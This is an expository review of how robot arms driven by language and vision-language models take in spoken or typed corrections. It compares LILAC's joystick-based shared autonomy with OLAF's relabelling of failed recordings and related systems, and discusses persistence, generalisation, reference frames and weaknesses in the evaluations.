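# Natural-language corrections for robots driven by language and vision-language models

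## Spoken corrections and what can become of them

A natural-language correction is something a person says or types to a robot, during or after an attempt at a task, about what it should do differently. Examples are "move a bit to the left" and "open the drawer first." The robots are mostly arms with a gripper, working at a table or a kitchen counter. Since 2023, several research groups have built systems in which such corrections change what the arm does. Some systems discard the correction within seconds, while in others it still affects what the robot does days later.

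Robots need correcting because long tasks offer many chances to fail. An arm that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time. A person can also correct the robot with a joystick or by moving its arm by hand, but *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes special equipment, skill or physical strength. Almost anyone can give a spoken correction, though spoken corrections tend to be vague. "A bit" gives no distance, and "left" depends on the reference frame (the viewpoint the speaker is using), which may be the speaker's own, the robot's or that of an object on the table.

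### How words reach the motors

A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. It is usually a neural network that takes camera images and joint positions and outputs small movements several times a second. Researchers often build one by imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person drives a robot arm through the task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the recorded actions. If each recording also carries a sentence describing the movement, the network learns to act on sentences. In the simplest version, training minimises the sum of ‖a − π(s, l)‖² over all recordings, where s is the camera image, l the sentence, a the recorded action and π(s, l) the network's output. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model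 on new data.

Many systems split the policy in two. A high-level policy uses the images to choose the next short command in words, such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy turns that command and the images into motor actions. Because the command is in ordinary language, a user can correct the robot by temporarily replacing it with a sentence of their own. The low-level policy acts on that sentence as it would on any other command, but this only works if the sentence is close to something the policy has learned to do.

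Two kinds of large model often fill these roles. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned from images and text and produces text, so it can choose commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM with further training on robot data, and produces robot actions from images and an instruction.

An instruction sets the robot's task before it starts, while a correction refers to an attempt already under way. Some phrases, such as "move left", could be either. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore gave operators two foot pedals to press while recording training data, one for instructions and one for corrections. A press on the correction pedal meant that the movement just before it was probably a mistake, and the researchers could cut that movement from the data so the robot would not learn to imitate it.

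### One sentence, four outcomes

Suppose a robot has the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". Its gripper comes down three centimetres to the right of the cup and is about to miss it. A person standing behind the robot and facing the same way says "move a bit to the left". The arm shifts, and the robot grasps the cup and puts it on the shelf.

A spoken correction may steer the arm once without changing anything in the robot, so the gripper will come down in the same wrong place tomorrow. LILAC, the system described in *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti et al., 2023), handles corrections this way. Each one applies until a newer one replaces it or the user dismisses it with a button.

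The system may instead keep the correction as text. A language model condenses the exchange into a note, such as "cup: grasp 3 cm left of the detected position", and a program stores it. When a later task involves a cup, the program looks for stored notes that resemble the task and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. This step is known as retrieval. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) take this approach with DROC, the system they present in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*. They observe that in earlier systems built on language models, a correction was lost once it no longer fitted into the model's input, which could happen as newer text was added.

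The correction can also become training data for the low-level policy. The recording from the second or two before the person spoke contains camera images paired with the actions that took the gripper too far right. A program replaces those actions with leftward ones and fine-tunes the policy on the edited recording. If this works, the gripper will come down over the cup next time without a correction. Liu and colleagues built OLAF on this idea.

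YAY Robot, a system by Shi and colleagues, saves the images from the moment of the intervention together with the words "move a bit to the left". It fine-tunes the high-level policy on such pairs and leaves motor control unchanged. The gripper may well miss the cup again, but the high-level policy should now produce "move a bit to the left" by itself, so the robot recovers without help.

### What it means for a correction to last

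A correction persists if it still changes behaviour in later attempts without anyone repeating it. In the example, a person could test this by putting the same cup in the same place the next morning, saying nothing, and seeing whether the robot picks it up. A correction generalizes if it also improves behaviour on objects, scenes or tasks other than the one in which the person gave it, for instance with a mug, or with the cup on a different table. A correction that only improves the robot's reach for one cup in one spot can persist without generalizing.

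Overgeneralization is the opposite fault, in which a correction changes behaviour in situations to which the user did not mean it to apply. For example, a robot that was told to move left when reaching for one cup might also shift left when the next cup is directly under the gripper, and miss it. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which following "Move to the left" literally makes no sense once the goal is on the robot's right. They use it to argue for retraining the policy rather than storing the sentence as a prompt, because training ties the leftward movement to the camera view in which it was appropriate. This is a good argument against storing the sentence alone, but a weaker one against storing a note that records a position relative to the cup, since that note includes some of the context.

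However a correction is stored, a sentence like "Move a bit to the left" doesn't specify how widely it applies. When the gripper misses a cup, the right scope depends on the cause. If someone knocked the camera, every reach is off by three centimetres and the correction should apply to all of them. If the cup's handle confused the vision software, the correction should apply only to cups with handles. If the miss was a one-off slip, the robot should not keep the correction.

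Researchers mostly rely on two measures. One is the autonomous success rate after learning. The updated robot attempts a task many times with nobody speaking, and its successes are compared with those of the base policy, which is the policy before any user corrections. The other is the number of corrections that people have to give on later tasks. Zha and colleagues define it as an average, J̄ = (1/N) Σ Jₖ, where Jₖ is the total number of corrections the user gives during task k and N is the number of tasks. If a cup takes four corrections, and then a mug, a glass and a jug take two, one and one, the average is two, though the decline from four to one is more interesting. Such a decline can also happen because the later tasks were easier or because the user learned which phrasings work, so it needs to be compared with results from the same system running without its memory.

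The interpretation of either number depends on the test. Repeating the corrected task tests whether the correction persists, while testing whether it generalizes requires new objects or tasks. A test can detect overgeneralization only if it includes cases where the correction should not apply. For example, if every test cup is to the left of the gripper, a robot that always shifts left will score well.

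A success rate measured while a person is still correcting the robot doesn't show that the corrections persist or generalize. Shi and colleagues found that success on long two-armed tasks such as packing a bag rose from 15% to 50% when a person corrected the robot as it worked, but a robot that discarded each correction after following it could have reached the same 50%. After fine-tuning on the collected corrections, with the robot choosing its own commands, success rose from 15% to 45%. This second increase is evidence of persistence, but much weaker evidence of generalization, because people had given the corrections on these same tasks.

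### DAgger, and words in place of actions

The methods that turn corrections into training data mostly follow DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning, which is that recordings of a skilled demonstrator contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. A gripper that has strayed three centimetres off course is in a position the training data hardly covers, so its next move is likely to be worse. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case. DAgger runs the current policy and records the states it reaches. An expert labels each state with the action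 they would have taken there, the policy is retrained on all the data gathered so far, and the process repeats. The bound on errors then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong move with few further errors. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, where a human supplied the labels, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. It outperformed earlier approaches on both.

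Labelling is the awkward step with a robot arm, because someone watching a recording cannot easily specify which motor command the arm should have received at each instant. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that people do this badly because human motor control depends on feedback that a recording does not give. Several systems therefore use the same scheme but take words from the user instead of actions. In OLAF, the user supplies a single sentence and a language model acts as the expert, choosing from a list the replacement action that best fits the sentence. Shi and colleagues apply the scheme to the high-level policy, whose outputs are already commands in words, so the user's sentence can serve as the label unchanged.

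### Work before 2023

Alexander Broad and colleagues (2017) enabled an assistive robot arm to accept corrections while it was moving, well before today's language models. According to *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024), the method broke the sentence down with a fixed grammar, and a probabilistic graph linked the phrases to features of the scene, each of which stood for a cost or a constraint. A motion planner then searched for the movement with the lowest total cost. The approach needed little data, but a fixed grammar covers only some of the many ways people phrase the same correction. Cui and colleagues add that the method required full knowledge of how the robot's surroundings behave.

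Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, kept the planner but replaced the grammar with a neural network. The planner minimises a task cost, such as the distance to the goal, plus a base cost that keeps the arm clear of collisions and within its joint limits. The network takes a camera image, the robot's state and the correction, and produces an additional cost and a mask. The mask determines how long the correction lasts. If it covers the whole scene, the system treats the correction as a constraint ("go slower", or an order to keep away from an object) and leaves it in the planner. Otherwise, the system treats the correction as an intermediate goal, switches off the original task cost until the arm reaches that goal, then drops the correction and resumes the original task. The paper calls the constraints "permanent", but the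 published algorithm starts with an empty list of them, so the user has to repeat them for each run.

In simulated scenes with two household objects, the planner alone failed 6.4% of the time. One correction fixed 81% of those failures, and a second raised that to 93%. A person was helping in these trials, so the results don't show whether a correction's effect persists. The results by type of sentence are more useful for the cup example. When the researchers took away the planner's goal coordinates and gave it only a sentence, plain directions succeeded 100% of the time and "stay away" sentences 95%, but "left of" some object succeeded only 45% of the time, and 12% on long paths. The network had difficulty finding the object and working out where its left side was. Without the camera image, it could still carry out "go left", but it failed at every task that referred to an object.

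Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, used no planner. Ten operators at Google spent about 2,700 hours driving four robot arms that pushed coloured plastic blocks around a board. Then 64 paid annotators watched the videos, marked where each recognisable movement began and ended, and described it as a command. This produced 299,000 short demonstrations with 87,000 different commands, and the researchers trained one policy on them by the squared-error method given earlier. Letting annotators mark the movements themselves seems to have mattered. When they described randomly cut clips instead, only 47% of their commands were directed at an object or location, compared with 83% when they marked the movements. Of the commands that people later gave the robot, 84% were directed at an object or location.

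The policy updated its movement five times a second and accepted a new command at any moment. Lynch and colleagues tested a sample of the 87,000 commands, including "nudge the yellow heart a bit right", and estimated a success rate of 93.5% (±3.4 points) for the full set. With a person guiding it step by step, the robot could arrange the blocks into a smiley face over several minutes, and one person could direct several robots at once. However, the network was trained before any of this guidance began and did not learn from it. A year later, Liu and colleagues criticized such systems for repeating errors that a person had already corrected, which forces the person to keep correcting them.

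## LILAC: corrections that last until the user dismisses them

The robots in Lynch and colleagues' experiments moved by themselves, and a person redirected them with new commands. With LILAC (Language-Informed Latent Actions with Corrections), which Cui and colleagues presented in early 2023, the user instead steers the robot arm with a joystick, and their words change what the joystick does. Roboticists call this shared autonomy because the person and the software jointly determine each movement.

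The idea comes from assistive robotics. Someone with limited mobility might control a robot arm with a joystick attached to their wheelchair. The joystick has two axes, but a gripper can move in three directions and rotate around three axes. The simplest workaround is to control two of these six motions at a time and switch between pairs, which is imprecise and tiring. LILA, the system that LILAC extends, uses the user's instruction to choose more helpful motions for the joystick to control. In an example from *LILA*, after the instruction "place the cereal bowl on the tray", one joystick axis might control the gripper's distance from the bowl and the other its angle to the grasping point.

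LILA accepts only one sentence per task. If the gripper reaches a bookshelf with its book slightly tilted, the user may be unable to level the book with the joystick. With LILAC, the user can say "tilt down a little bit" and then tilt the gripper by pushing the joystick sideways.

### From a sentence to a joystick axis

The software first converts the user's sentence into a vector with a small pretrained language model and finds the training sentence with the closest vector. The rest of the system uses that training sentence in place of the user's wording. Cui and colleagues included this step for safety, because a network trained on so little data could respond erratically to a slightly unfamiliar phrasing. As a result, LILAC can act only on sentences from its training data. The lookup returns the nearest one even when none is close to what the user meant, and the paper describes no threshold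 for rejecting a poor match.

A number called α then determines whether the scene matters. It is 1 for "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", which calls for different movements depending on where the book is, and 0 for "Tilt down a little bit", which calls for the same movement anywhere. Cui and colleagues had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, assign these values from the wording alone. "No, the blue!" names no object but still depends on where the blue marker is, so the simpler method of counting the objects in a sentence would have mislabelled it. The researchers limited themselves to ten minutes to write the prompt and set aside five sentences to check it. GPT-3 then labelled all the training sentences before training began. *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*, by Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues, describes an earlier version of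 LILAC that also used a value of 0.5 for sentences that depend partly on the scene.

The network encodes the scene as a vector h, which covers the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and angle, and the coordinates of every object. It takes no camera images, so another program has to supply the object coordinates. The gate then computes

αh + (1 − α)b,

where b is a constant vector learned in training. When α is 0, the scene drops out and only b remains. This saves a lot of data. Without the gate, the researchers would have had to record "to the left" from several different arm positions before the network learned that the position is irrelevant. With it, they say, one recording is enough.

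The vector for the sentence rescales and shifts the result, and a final layer turns it into a matrix B with six rows and two columns. Each column is a direction of movement for one joystick axis. A standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, makes the columns perpendicular so that the two axes never duplicate each other. If z is the joystick's position, the robot's action is

a = Bz.

Suppose the user says "to the left" and the first column of B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the second number is leftward movement. Pushing the joystick halfway along its first axis gives z = (0.5, 0), and the gripper moves left at half speed. Pushing it the opposite way moves the gripper right. If the user lets go, z is zero, so a is zero and the arm stops. A correction therefore never moves the robot without joystick input. The user also controls the distance by hand, so the system doesn't have to work out how far "a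 bit" is.

The training data contains no joystick movements, because the researchers recorded it by guiding the arm by hand. During training, an extra layer compresses each recorded six-number action into two numbers, which stand in for the joystick input. Training minimises ‖a − Bz‖², the squared difference between the recorded action and the one that B reconstructs from those two numbers. This difference is small only when the columns of B line up with the directions in which the arm moved after that sentence (and, if α is 1, in that situation). After training, the researchers discard the extra layer, and the user supplies the two numbers with the joystick. The network has 188,000 weights and trains on a laptop.

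### The stack and the button

LILAC keeps corrections in a stack, a list with the newest item on top. The network receives only the sentence on top. Suppose the task is to water a plant, and the user says "to the left" and then "tilt down". The joystick now tilts the gripper. Pressing a button removes "tilt down", and the joystick goes back to moving the gripper left and right. Pressing it again removes "to the left" and restores the controls for watering the plant.

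The user decides when a correction has served its purpose. For intermediate goals, Sharma and colleagues left this decision to the planner, which worked only if the software had placed the goal correctly. LILAC's software doesn't have to make this decision, but a user who forgets to press the button stays in correction mode. A correction can last two seconds or the rest of the task, but the design does not carry the stack over to the next attempt.

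### A study with twelve students

Cui and colleagues recorded 50 full demonstrations, about ten for each of five desk tasks. The tasks were throwing away a crumpled piece of paper, putting a marker in a tin, opening a drawer by its small knob, sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and watering a plant (with marbles instead of water). To collect corrections, they replayed the demonstrations, stopped at random moments and recorded a short movement to go with a phrase such as "to the right" or "towards the blue marker". This took less than two hours. They did all the recording themselves, so each movement reflects what they took its phrase to mean.

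Twelve university students then tried three control methods in shuffled order: LILAC, LILA, and an imitation-learning policy that worked without a joystick. Only four of the students had driven a robot by remote control before. Each student attempted three of the five tasks twice with each method, for a total of 72 attempts per method. The paper calls the corrections "utterances" but doesn't specify whether they were typed into the computer or transcribed by speech recognition.

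The researchers scored four stages of each task: reaching the object, grasping it, moving it to the target and completing the task. LILAC had the highest success rate at all four. Its lead over both other methods was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for grasping, moving and completing, but not for reaching. The students also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey questions, including ease of use.

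The gains came after the reaching stage, probably because reaching an object takes less precision than grasping it. In example runs of the drawer task, the imitation policy never reached the drawer. With both LILA and LILAC, the gripper reached the drawer but got stuck at the knob, and the LILAC user freed it with corrections. In the watering task, the imitation policy knocked over the cup and LILA's user could not grasp it, while LILAC's user completed the whole pour with two corrections in quick succession. Across all the students' drawer attempts, the arm stayed closer to the positions in the training data with LILAC than with LILA. Timely corrections seem to have limited the drift away from familiar situations, a problem DAgger also tries to address.

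The comparison with the imitation policy isn't very informative, because that policy had only 50 demonstrations and, as Cui and colleagues point out, such policies need hundreds or thousands. LILA is the better comparison, because Cui and colleagues trained it on the same recordings and gave it the same architecture without the GPT-3 gate. But LILAC also let users speak again in the middle of a task, so the study can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of these corrections. A third version that accepted corrections but had no gate would have shown whether the gate matters as much as the paper suggests.

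The study also didn't have students use an ordinary joystick with fixed axes. Karamcheti and colleagues had included that comparison in an earlier study with five people, who spoke their corrections while an experimenter typed them. LILAC clearly beat LILA there too, but its success rate was only slightly higher than the ordinary joystick's, and users' opinions of the two were mixed. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest this may be because three of the five users had driven robots before, everyone had more practice time than in previous work, and the tasks were fairly simple. They also found that the ordinary controls required many more fast joystick movements. With five users each doing one task, none of this is strong evidence in either direction.

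### Users who relied on corrections for almost everything

Some of the twelve students soon stopped using the axes that the task instruction had given them and did most of the task through corrections, moving the gripper along one axis at a time. Used this way, LILAC works much like an ordinary joystick, except that the user switches axes with words instead of a button. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it "glorified end-effector control" (the end-effector is the gripper).

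This makes the missing comparison more important. LILA's users could not switch to a single axis when they got stuck, so part of LILAC's lead may come from having plain axes available. The students' behaviour also suggests that the learned axes were often not very good, since people had little reason to abandon controls that moved the robot as they wanted. Cui and colleagues expect single-axis driving to fail on tasks that require three or more kinds of movement at once, and to become frustratingly slow on long tasks such as making a cup of tea.

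More recent systems reduce how much the user has to steer by letting a large model handle the easy parts of a task. *Assistron* (2026) combines voice and joystick input with a VLA that can move the arm on its own. In its user study, people gave input for about 183 seconds of a 324.5-second task (56.5%). Direct joystick control was slightly faster overall, at 305.9 seconds, but kept the user busy for longer.

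### "The other way", and whose left

LILAC cannot interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that", because both refer to something earlier and the network receives only the latest sentence. The previous correction is still in the stack, one place down, but it doesn't affect how the system interprets the new one. Users can partly work around this by pushing the joystick in the opposite direction. They can also cancel a correction with the button, although this doesn't return the arm to where it was.

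The students also used different reference frames when they said "rotate" or "tilt". Some meant the movement as seen from where they were, and others meant it from the robot's point of view. LILAC can't tell which they mean, because its inputs don't include the user's position, and for a sentence with an α of 0 the network also ignores the scene. A user facing the robot can fix a misinterpretation by pushing the joystick the other way, since the robot's left is their right. But if the user is standing at the robot's side, "tilt forward" may describe a rotation around a different axis, and then neither direction of the joystick is correct.

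One solution is to pick a frame in advance. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) reports that English speakers who don't specify a viewpoint usually mean their own, and the prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a system for steering robot policies, fixes directions and rotations to the user's perspective. But people don't keep to one frame. When *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) examined how people describe where an object should go, only 27.4% of their references relied on their own body, hand or facing direction. They also switched between kinds of reference within a single sequence, often without signaling the change.

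Larger models have not solved the problem. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) found that RoboBrain2.5, a VLM for robots, tends to interpret directions from the camera's viewpoint, even when people would mean the object's own left or right. Explaining in the prompt how to convert between the two viewpoints did not work reliably, so the researchers built a separate conversion step. DROC, which came out later in 2023 than LILAC, uses a language model to interpret corrections based on the earlier exchange and the likely reference frame.

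Two people usually sort out such confusion by talking. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes two players who need several turns to agree on whose "right" one of them means. Even then, the listener misinterprets the next instruction, to go left, because they have switched to the speaker's viewpoint. LILAC can't ask questions, so its users find out how it interpreted their words by nudging the joystick and watching the arm. This is at least fairly safe, since the arm stops when they let go.

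### The next user gets the same robot

LILAC's weights don't change while people use it. If the gripper always reaches the bookshelf at a slight tilt, every user has to say "tilt down", no matter how many people have said it before. Any improvement between a student's first and second attempts must have come from the student or from luck.

An autonomous success rate, the usual test of whether corrections persist, would be meaningless for LILAC because the arm doesn't move unless someone touches the joystick. Cui and colleagues argue that corrections transfer across tasks, and "to the left" does work as well with the drawer as with the book. But that ability comes from the researchers' recordings and the gate, and LILAC had it before any student spoke.

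Karamcheti and colleagues had planned to learn the values of α from users' feedback, and to let people teach the robot new phrases such as "flip over the cup" while using it. The 2023 version does neither. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) objects to shared control in general because it requires a person in every episode. This matters less for the wheelchair user LILAC's designers had in mind, who is there anyway and may well want to steer, but even they would presumably get tired of saying "tilt down" at the same shelf every day.

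## OLAF: rewriting the robot's mistakes and retraining it

OLAF (Operation-relabeled Learning with Language Feedback) rewrites the recording of a robot's mistake and retrains the policy on it. Liu and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. They call it the first system to update a robot's neural network from ordinary users' verbal corrections, although the user in their experiments typed the corrections.

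### From the stop button to new training data

The base policy learns a single task from 50 remote-controlled demonstrations in simulation or 40 on a real arm. Its only inputs are the arm's position and images from two cameras, one facing the workspace and one on the wrist, so it does not take language as input.

A person watches the robot and presses a stop button if they think it won't finish the task. They then type what it should have done. In one example, the robot is supposed to put the tomato sauce in a basket, but its arm moves to the right. The user types, "Stop. To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."

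People take a second or two to notice a mistake and react, so OLAF treats the last 15 time steps recorded before the stop (about two seconds) as the mistake and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Sirius, an earlier method by some of the same authors that learns from physical corrections, discards these 15 steps. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on what happens after an intervention learns to recover from the mistake, but one that also sees the right actions for those two seconds can learn to avoid it.

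GPT-4 supplies the new actions without seeing any images. The program gives it the positions and angles of the gripper and the objects as whole numbers, a description of the task, and the user's sentence. GPT-4 first decides whether the sentence concerns opening or closing the gripper. It then picks one of eight movements: forward, backward, left, right, up, down, or a turn of the gripper in either direction. If δ is the chosen movement and aₜ is the robot's recorded action at step t, the new training action is

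âₜ = aₜ + δ

for each of the 15 steps. Every δ has the same size, roughly that of the robot's average action. "Slightly to the left" and "far to the left" therefore lead to the same change in the training data.

Liu and colleagues compared this design with three others on a task with a square nut. The policy succeeded 49.3% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the whole action itself, 52.0% when it edited the robot's action, and 54.0% when a single-axis movement replaced the robot's action. Adding the movement to the robot's action raised success to 59.0%. Querying separately for each of the 15 steps raised it only to 60.7%, so they settled on one query per correction. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

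Lastly, behaviour cloning trains the policy on the original demonstrations and the rewritten recordings together. It maximises the average of log π(a | h), where a is a recorded or rewritten action and h is the recent history of what the robot sensed. The cycle could then repeat with the new policy, as in DAgger, but Liu and colleagues ran it only once.

The prompt defines "left" as a decrease in the y coordinate, whoever is speaking. If a user facing the robot means their own left, the program could train the policy to move the wrong way. A LILAC user would notice this when they first pushed the joystick, but with OLAF the arm has already stopped, so the user might not discover the error until after retraining.

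### The square nut in numbers

In the nut task, the robot has to grasp a square nut by its handle and put it on a peg. In one of the paper's prompts, the gripper is open at (−7, 7, 97) and the handle is at (−16, 13, 83). The x coordinate increases forwards, y to the right and z upwards, so the handle is 9 units behind the gripper, 6 to its right and 14 below it. The user typed that the robot should not close the gripper yet and "should move backwards to aim at the handle first".

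GPT-4 correctly identifies that the robot is still approaching the handle. It then gives the required movement as backwards and slightly to the left, but "left" is wrong because the handle is on the right. It still picks the correct movement, 20 units backwards with the gripper open, because it can choose only one axis and the user has named one. Suppose that at one of the 15 steps the robot was moving by (10, 5, −10), which is forwards, right and down. The new training action is (−10, 5, −10), which moves the arm backwards and keeps the rightward and downward parts, which were correct.

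The sentence matters in this example because the largest gap in position is vertical, so GPT-4 might well have chosen "down" based on distance alone. In another of the paper's prompts, the nut is 32 units behind the gripper, 10 to its right and 7 below it, and the user typed "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." This correction adds almost nothing to the task description, and the coordinates already suggest moving backwards.

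### Why retrain instead of storing the sentence

Liu and colleagues' argument against storing the sentence also applies to the tomato sauce. A saved "move to the left" would send the robot the wrong way if the sauce were on its right. OLAF instead stores 15 moments when the cameras showed the sauce to the left of the gripper, each paired with an action that moves further left. When the sauce is on the right, the images are different, so the policy can act as the demonstrations taught it.

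Liu and colleagues also point out that retraining keeps the language model out of the control loop. Their policy produces an action in under 0.1 seconds, while querying a language model takes one to five seconds. Any system that queries a language model at every step faces this delay, however well its stored notes are worded.

The OLAF paper does not compare OLAF with a system that stores text, or report results separately for goals on the left and on the right. Some later evidence comes from *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), which describes a system that converts a sentence into a short, fixed movement and adds it at the same point in every attempt. On a task of putting a mug in a microwave, the movement rescued 5 of 9 failed attempts but spoiled 8 of 41 that had succeeded without it, as one might expect from a correction that ignores what the robot sees.

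Corrections stored in a robot's weights are hard to remove. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had three scripted users correct simulated robots in turn, and trained the robots further after each session. They then tried to recover the policy that would have resulted if one of the users had never taken part. When users took full control, repeating the other users' training sessions in their original order recovered this policy, but deleting the user's data and retraining on everything else at once did not. When users only nudged the robot's action part of the way towards their own, none of the methods they tested recovered the policy, because each recorded correction still contained some of the robot's own behaviour, which the removed user had helped to shape.

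OLAF's rewritten actions also contain the robot's own action, so they probably belong to the harder case. This could matter in a household where several people correct the same robot for months. It would not matter in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because one person gave the corrections in a single round, so someone could delete those recordings and train again from the demonstrations.

### Results with corrections only

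Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks. For the first results, they used only the part of each recording before the stop, so the policy learned nothing from physical corrections. The baseline, called self-imitation, trained on the same recordings without changing any actions. "Detailed" corrections gave a direction, as in "Move toward to the left to grasp the cup", while "short" ones only named the object, as in "Move closer to the cup". In another version, GPT-4 chose the movements without a sentence from the user.

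The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs. The last column is the plain average of the four tasks.

| Training data | Pick Place Can | Threading | Square | Coffee Machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imitation | 73.6 ± 4.5 | 53.3 ± 3.8 | 41.0 ± 2.2 | 16.0 ± 2.8 | 46.0 |
| OLAF, no words | 81.3 ± 3.4 | 51.0 ± 0.8 | 44.0 ± 7.2 | 45.3 ± 2.5 | 55.4 |
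| OLAF, short corrections | 82.6 ± 1.9 | 51.0 ± 1.4 | 48.7 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 1.9 | 57.4 |
| OLAF, detailed corrections | 84.6 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 2.5 | 59.0 ± 7.1 | 51.0 ± 1.4 | 63.8 |

With detailed corrections, OLAF did better than the baseline on every task, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The abstract's figure of 20.0% also includes the experiments on a real arm. Nobody spoke to the robot during the tests, so the improvement persisted without further corrections.

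The baseline is weak, though. It imitates the robot's own failed attempts, including the two seconds before each stop, which may have made it worse than the policy the researchers started with. The paper's tables don't include the base policy's success rate, so they don't show how much retraining improved the robot. A version that only deleted the last 15 steps would also have been a useful comparison, because some of OLAF's advantage may come from no longer imitating the mistake.

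Liu and colleagues tested each policy at ten points during training, with 50 trials each time, and reported the best result, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. The amount of data is unclear because the main text gives 100 recorded attempts per task and the appendix gives 50.

### About half of the gain came without words

Even without the user's words, OLAF beat the baseline by about 9.4 points on average, a little over half of the 17.8-point gain. Short corrections added 2 points to that, and detailed ones added 8.4. Detailed corrections mostly add the direction of movement, so stating a direction seems to have helped much more than naming the object.

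But the average depends heavily on the coffee machine task. There, the wordless version gained 29.3 of the 35 points, while on the other three tasks it gained only 2.8 points on average, compared with 12.1 for detailed corrections. On Threading it did slightly worse than the baseline. GPT-4 could apparently infer the problem at the coffee machine from the coordinates, but on the other tasks it mostly needed the user's help.

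In the wordless version, a person still pressed the stop button, which marked the two seconds that needed rewriting. This version also had the exact position of every object from the simulator and a task description the researchers wrote by hand.

Later work suggests that these advantages matter. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, GPT-5 mini, a newer OpenAI model, was given videos of failed attempts and wrote corrections of the same kind as a person's. None of them rescued a failed attempt, even after up to ten tries. GPT-5 mini had to estimate from video how large each error was and when it happened, whereas GPT-4 in OLAF received the coordinates and always added a movement of the same size to the same two seconds.

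On a real robot, the coordinates can be wrong. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a gripper that releases an object too far above a surface because the robot's depth estimate is wrong. A person sees the gap immediately, but a model that relies on the camera images may well miss it. OLAF's simulations contained no such sensor errors, so the results without verbal corrections are probably better than they would be on a real robot.

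### Adding physical corrections

Liu and colleagues also tested OLAF with physical corrections. After the stop, a PhD student with robotics experience took over the arm and drove it into a better position. The baseline that imitated everything, including these interventions, averaged 81.3% in simulation, compared with 63.8% for OLAF using words alone. Adding OLAF's rewriting raised the baseline's average by 4.7 points. When the researchers combined OLAF with Sirius, which gives more weight to interventions and less to the moments before them, it added only about one point to what Sirius achieved alone. In simulation, words were of limited extra use when a skilled person could also take the controls, but many users will have neither the equipment nor the skill to do so.

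The results on the real arm look stronger. OLAF raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on a task where the robot put a can of peas and some popcorn into a bin. On a second task, putting a can of peaches in a drawer and a box of chocolate in a basket, success rose from 52.9% to 70.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that mistakes do more harm in these longer tasks. In their example, the baseline policy learned to drop an object because the recordings contained accidental drops, and it could not always recover.

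With 34 trials per policy, these percentages correspond to 12 and 25 successes on the first task and 18 and 24 on the second. The difference on the second task could easily be chance, and each policy comes from a single training run. Both methods also learned from the physical interventions. The experiment shows that rewriting the last two seconds helped on the first task, but not how much of the improvement came from the user's sentences, because it included no version without words and none with words alone.

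All the corrections came from one computer science undergraduate with no robotics experience. This supports the claim that the user doesn't need to be a roboticist, but it is little evidence of how OLAF would handle the range of phrasings that different people use. The researchers tested each policy on the task it had been corrected on, so the results don't show whether the policies generalize to other tasks.

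### Doing without object positions

OLAF's policy works from camera images, but GPT-4 needs a list of coordinates to rewrite the training data. On the real arm, a separate program estimated the objects' positions and angles. Liu and colleagues hoped that later systems could do without this list and the hand-written task descriptions.

The closest later method is probably the one in *RoboThink*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They add a constant error to a robot's motion commands, so that the arm keeps drifting to one side. A general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimates the drift from camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements. A program subtracts the estimate from the policy's planned action and uses the result as a training target. The arithmetic is nearly the same as OLAF's, but it uses no object coordinates. On tasks left out of this training, success rose from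 9% to 87% with a fixed drift and from 42% to 84% with a random one.

Here, though, the corrections come from the model, and the robot keeps needing them. The policy receives phrases such as "push right, slightly" as an input and learns to follow them. Zhang and colleagues pair the same images with different feedback and different target actions to stop the policy from guessing the right action from the images alone. OLAF instead trains the policy to produce the corrected action from what it senses, without the sentence. A drift is also easier to diagnose than a badly aimed grasp, because it shows up in the arm's movements and the model doesn't have to locate an object to within a few centimetres.

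*ORPA* (Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network that takes camera images and a signal such as "too left" and adjusts the actions of a frozen policy. The size of the adjustment can vary with the situation, whereas OLAF's δ is fixed. Success rose from 60.0% to 92.3% when two arms passed a cube between them, and from 60.0% to 80.3% on an insertion task. The signals were limited to a short fixed list. The robot also received them during these attempts, so the results do not show that any improvement persists without them.

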